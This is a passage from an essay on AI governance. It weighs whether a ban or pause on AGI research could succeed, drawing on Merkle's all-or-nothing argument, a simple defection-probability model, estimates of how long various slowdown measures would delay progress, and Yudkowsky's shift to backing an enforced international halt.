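The voluntary review is a discouraging model for AI research in general. AI researchers publish far more than 100 papers a year, and no agency could judge them all before they appeared. The NSA expected even a small field to outgrow the arrangement. A government that relied on reading papers would also miss any research that the leading companies don't write up.

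The pause is more encouraging for anyone who wants to restrain AI research, because it suggests that officials can slow a line of work at the leading companies within months, without a new law. But the officials asked for little, since cryptography is a sideline for these companies. Its dangers are also easy to explain to a government that has worried about codes for a century. A request to stop research towards AGI would threaten the companies' main business, and such a pause would be hard to keep secret from investors and staff. Officials would also have to decide which research counted. That is fairly easy for code-breaking, but almost any work that makes a model more capable might bring AGI closer.

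## Does a single leak defeat a ban?

Even a ban on AGI research that nearly everyone obeyed would have some defectors. Critics often conclude from this that a ban is useless, as if it could only succeed completely or fail completely.

### Merkle's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ralph Merkle, who co-invented public-key cryptography in the 1970s and whose paper Gilmore posted to Usenet in 1989. By 2000 Merkle was working on nanotechnology, one of the fields Bill Joy wanted society to give up, and a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery interviewed him about Joy's proposal. Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If 99.99% of people comply, he reasoned, the remaining 0.01% will develop the technology, and they are the people who care least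 about the danger.

This is a good argument only when one success would be decisive and the people who ignore the ban are close to succeeding.

One violation did not defeat the restrictions on editing babies' genes. A scientist in China edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, and he went to prison for it. By Merkle's standard the restrictions had failed, but hardly anyone followed his example, and a few edited children don't change the world for everybody else. North Korea's bomb didn't end the effort to stop other countries from getting one either. AGI might be different if the first system could take control from people, or quickly give its owner power over everyone else. But if the main danger is that many people will misuse it, a ban that keeps it rare would still help.

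Merkle's percentage doesn't specify who the defectors are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If there are 50,000, then 0.01% is five people. Five people were more than enough to write PGP, but they can't train a frontier model without a data centre. Merkle is right to worry if the 0.01% is a government with 100,000 chips.

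### How many could defect

A simple model shows why the number of capable actors matters so much. Suppose *N* actors could each build the forbidden thing, and each independently breaks the ban in a given year with probability *p*. The chance that nobody breaks it that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is small, this is close to e^(−*Np*), so it depends almost entirely on *Np*, the average number of actors who break the ban in a year.

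| Capable actors | Yearly chance that each defects | Expected defections a year | Chance of none in one year | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 90% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 13% | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |

If five actors each have a 2% chance of defecting in a given year, probably none of them will. Among a hundred thousand actors who are each 200 times less likely to defect, at least one almost certainly will. To match the five actors' odds of no defections, each of the hundred thousand would need a yearly chance of defecting of about one in a million.

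Being software matters in the formula only because it tends to make *N* large, as it did with PGP. A physical object that 100,000 people can make at home belongs in the bottom rows of the table, far below software that only five organisations can make. For now, the hardware needed for training keeps AGI much nearer the top.

The model is crude, and its assumptions matter:

- All actors are equally likely to defect. If one of the five has a 50% chance and the others have 2%, the chance of a quiet year drops to 46%, nearly all because of that one.
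- They decide independently. If all five would defect together or not at all, the chance of none doing so would be 98%.
- Every attempt succeeds. If inspectors stopped 99% of attempts, 100,000 actors at 0.01% would be about as safe as five uninspected actors at 2%.
- *N* stays the same. If five actors became ten the next year, then twenty, and so on, the chance of five years without a defection would fall from 60% to 4%.

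The last assumption is the least realistic, since compute needs keep falling. Yudkowsky had a rough version of this worry in 2001. He thought that once computing power was plentiful enough to give careless projects an advantage, humanity might survive ten leading AI projects but not a hundred.

### Limiting use and preventing a first creation

The export rules on encryption were meant to limit the use of a tool that already existed, so they could still work even if a few thousand copies of PGP spread. A ban on AGI is meant to prevent or delay the first AGI. If a single AGI would be decisive, one successful violation would defeat the ban.

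This makes Merkle's argument stronger against a ban on AGI than it was against the export rules, though people don't usually use the precedent this way. But nobody can leak a copy of an AGI before the first one exists. Published algorithms, smuggled chips and stolen weights from weaker models can all bring a defector closer, but unlike PGP's users, who had a finished program, the defector still has to do the rest of the work.

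Defectors may also slow down when everyone else stops. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Merkle's 0.01% carry on at full speed, but a company that has been following the leader has to work out the next advances itself once the leader stops. The size of this effect depends on how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from American ones, which is hard to measure from outside.

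### What a delay is worth

Merkle's argument also leaves out time. If the careless 0.01% build the technology twenty years later than the careful majority would have, the ban has delayed it by twenty years. That delay may or may not be worth having a worse builder.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that relinquishing a dangerous technology makes sense only if delaying it by a few years is worth having a noncompliant state or faction develop it first. He thought the delay was plainly not worth it.

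Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued the other side in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She suspected that people worried about AI tended to treat any force as either zero or infinite, and so dismissed a pause that can't last forever or a rule that misses one project as worthless, though she added that this might be unfair to them. A delay of a year or two seemed valuable to her because safety researchers would keep working, governments that couldn't cooperate one year might manage it the next, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020. One extra year might therefore be enough to secure further delay.

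She also listed valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. There was no treaty, yet no rogue vaccine maker went ahead. This shows that technology isn't unstoppable in general, but it doesn't show that AGI would be easy to stop, because a strep vaccine doesn't promise military power or trillions of dollars.

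Grace's argument also weakens Yudkowsky's old objection that Congress would choose the wrong rules. Regulation needs the right rules to make AI safe, but it may not need them just to slow AI down, because badly designed rules often slow things down.

A measure may delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than it delays the work it restricts. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the model behind the figure was slightly too pessimistic. The estimated delay is so short because Anthropic's research continues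 in the meantime, so the postponed run can presumably use better methods.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to trying 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of such a wait in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI, or superintelligence, means AI far more capable than people at every mental task.) In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a harsher measure, which would cap the share of its computing power a company could use to make models more capable.

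| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

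All of these figures come from the same organisation or its model, and the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland also stresses that the ranges around his medians are very wide. Still, the differences between the measures are too large to ignore. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI research would probably be fully automated during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. On that schedule, a three-day delay would make almost no difference, while a year's delay would at least double the time left.

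The short delays in the table result from what the measures allow, not from cheating. During a waiting period, for example, researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one. Merkle worried about people who ignore a ban, but a ban that allows this much would achieve little even if everyone obeyed it.

### Yudkowsky's change of position

Yudkowsky, who in 2001 could see no possible way to make relinquishment work, now wants an international halt backed by force.

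In 2022 he was still saying that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere" (the graphics chips used for AI) and algorithms kept improving. Grace quotes his estimate that two years after one actor became able to destroy the world, five others could too. He wrote that even if every powerful actor held back, that would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both nearly stopped worldwide.

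In a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would track every AI chip sold, keep lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improved, and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that a congressman held up the 2025 book in the chambers of Congress.

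Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's institute, drafted a treaty to go with this position, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra took, and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed earlier for each chip, sixteen would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise let the same sixteen chips do more every year. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, direct action to disrupt their projects.

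The most important change in Yudkowsky's thinking between the two positions was about who could build AI safely. In 2001 he expected the first builders to have a decent chance of getting it right, so a ban that would probably fail looked worse to him than going ahead. By 2025 he thought the result would be fatal whoever built it. If the risk is close to 100% regardless of the builder, even the 1% chance of success he had once given relinquishment is better than none. On this view, Merkle's contrast between responsible and irresponsible developers no longer matters, because AI built by either would kill everyone.

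The technology also changed. In 2001 he took seriously the idea that a brilliant enough person might build AI on a single personal computer, while the treaty depends on frontier training runs needing thousands of specialised chips. He also stopped expecting compliance to come from agreement. He had mocked Joy for writing as if humanity were a "we", but a coalition led by two superpowers can coerce countries that don't feel part of it. The treaty's aim is also more modest than Joy's in one respect, because the halt would end once people knew how to build superintelligence safely, perhaps after decades.

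Yudkowsky still accepts Merkle's premise that one success is decisive, which is why his proposed halt has to cover the whole world and apply to as few as sixteen chips. Merkle concluded from the same premise that nobody should attempt a ban.

### The case that a halt is unenforceable

Amodei, who favours slowing down, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". As Lifland quotes him, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first concerns whether a halt would last, since the other two are reasons not to want one. That first reason assumes that authoritarian states would not stop.

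The treaty's drafters expect that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and could use it to speed up again. That might make a slowdown acceptable, but it doesn't help with a halt of several decades, because China could build more chips in that time.

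With so few actors, the critics' case depends on the chance that each one defects (*p*) rather than on the number of actors (*N*). Governments are much harder to police than hackers, and they have more to gain from defecting. If the United States and China each had a 20% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that neither had defected would be 64% after one year and 11% after five.

Grace used simple games to show what such a government's choice might depend on. In one of them, a player spends 1 unit to build. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but building may also destroy everything, in which case both lose 10. A player who puts the risk of destruction below 45% should always build. Between 45% and 90%, each player should do whatever the other does, so an agreement not to build can last. Above 90%, nobody should build. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact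 percentages mean little. But the games suggest that a halt depends heavily on governments believing in the danger, and that a government that puts the risk at 10% would do better to cheat. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction ought to be enough to persuade world leaders, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist yet.

Other critics accept that governments might enforce a halt but fear the measures it would require. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, told Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that six billion people would never go along voluntarily, and that forcing them would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Scher and colleagues reply that tracking chips and a few thousand researchers is less intrusive than coercing billions of people, and that a superintelligence controlled by one company would be a greater threat to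 freedom. They concede that if algorithms improved enough to make home computers dangerous, monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

The AI Futures Project takes a position between the two camps. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. A delay would also require an international agreement, so it would face many of the same problems, though for fourteen years instead of several decades.

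Scher and colleagues describe another way a ban could fail, even without a leak. A government that merely suspects a secret project may decide that its safest course is to leave the agreement and build superintelligence first. They therefore devote much of the treaty to letting the United States and China check on each other.
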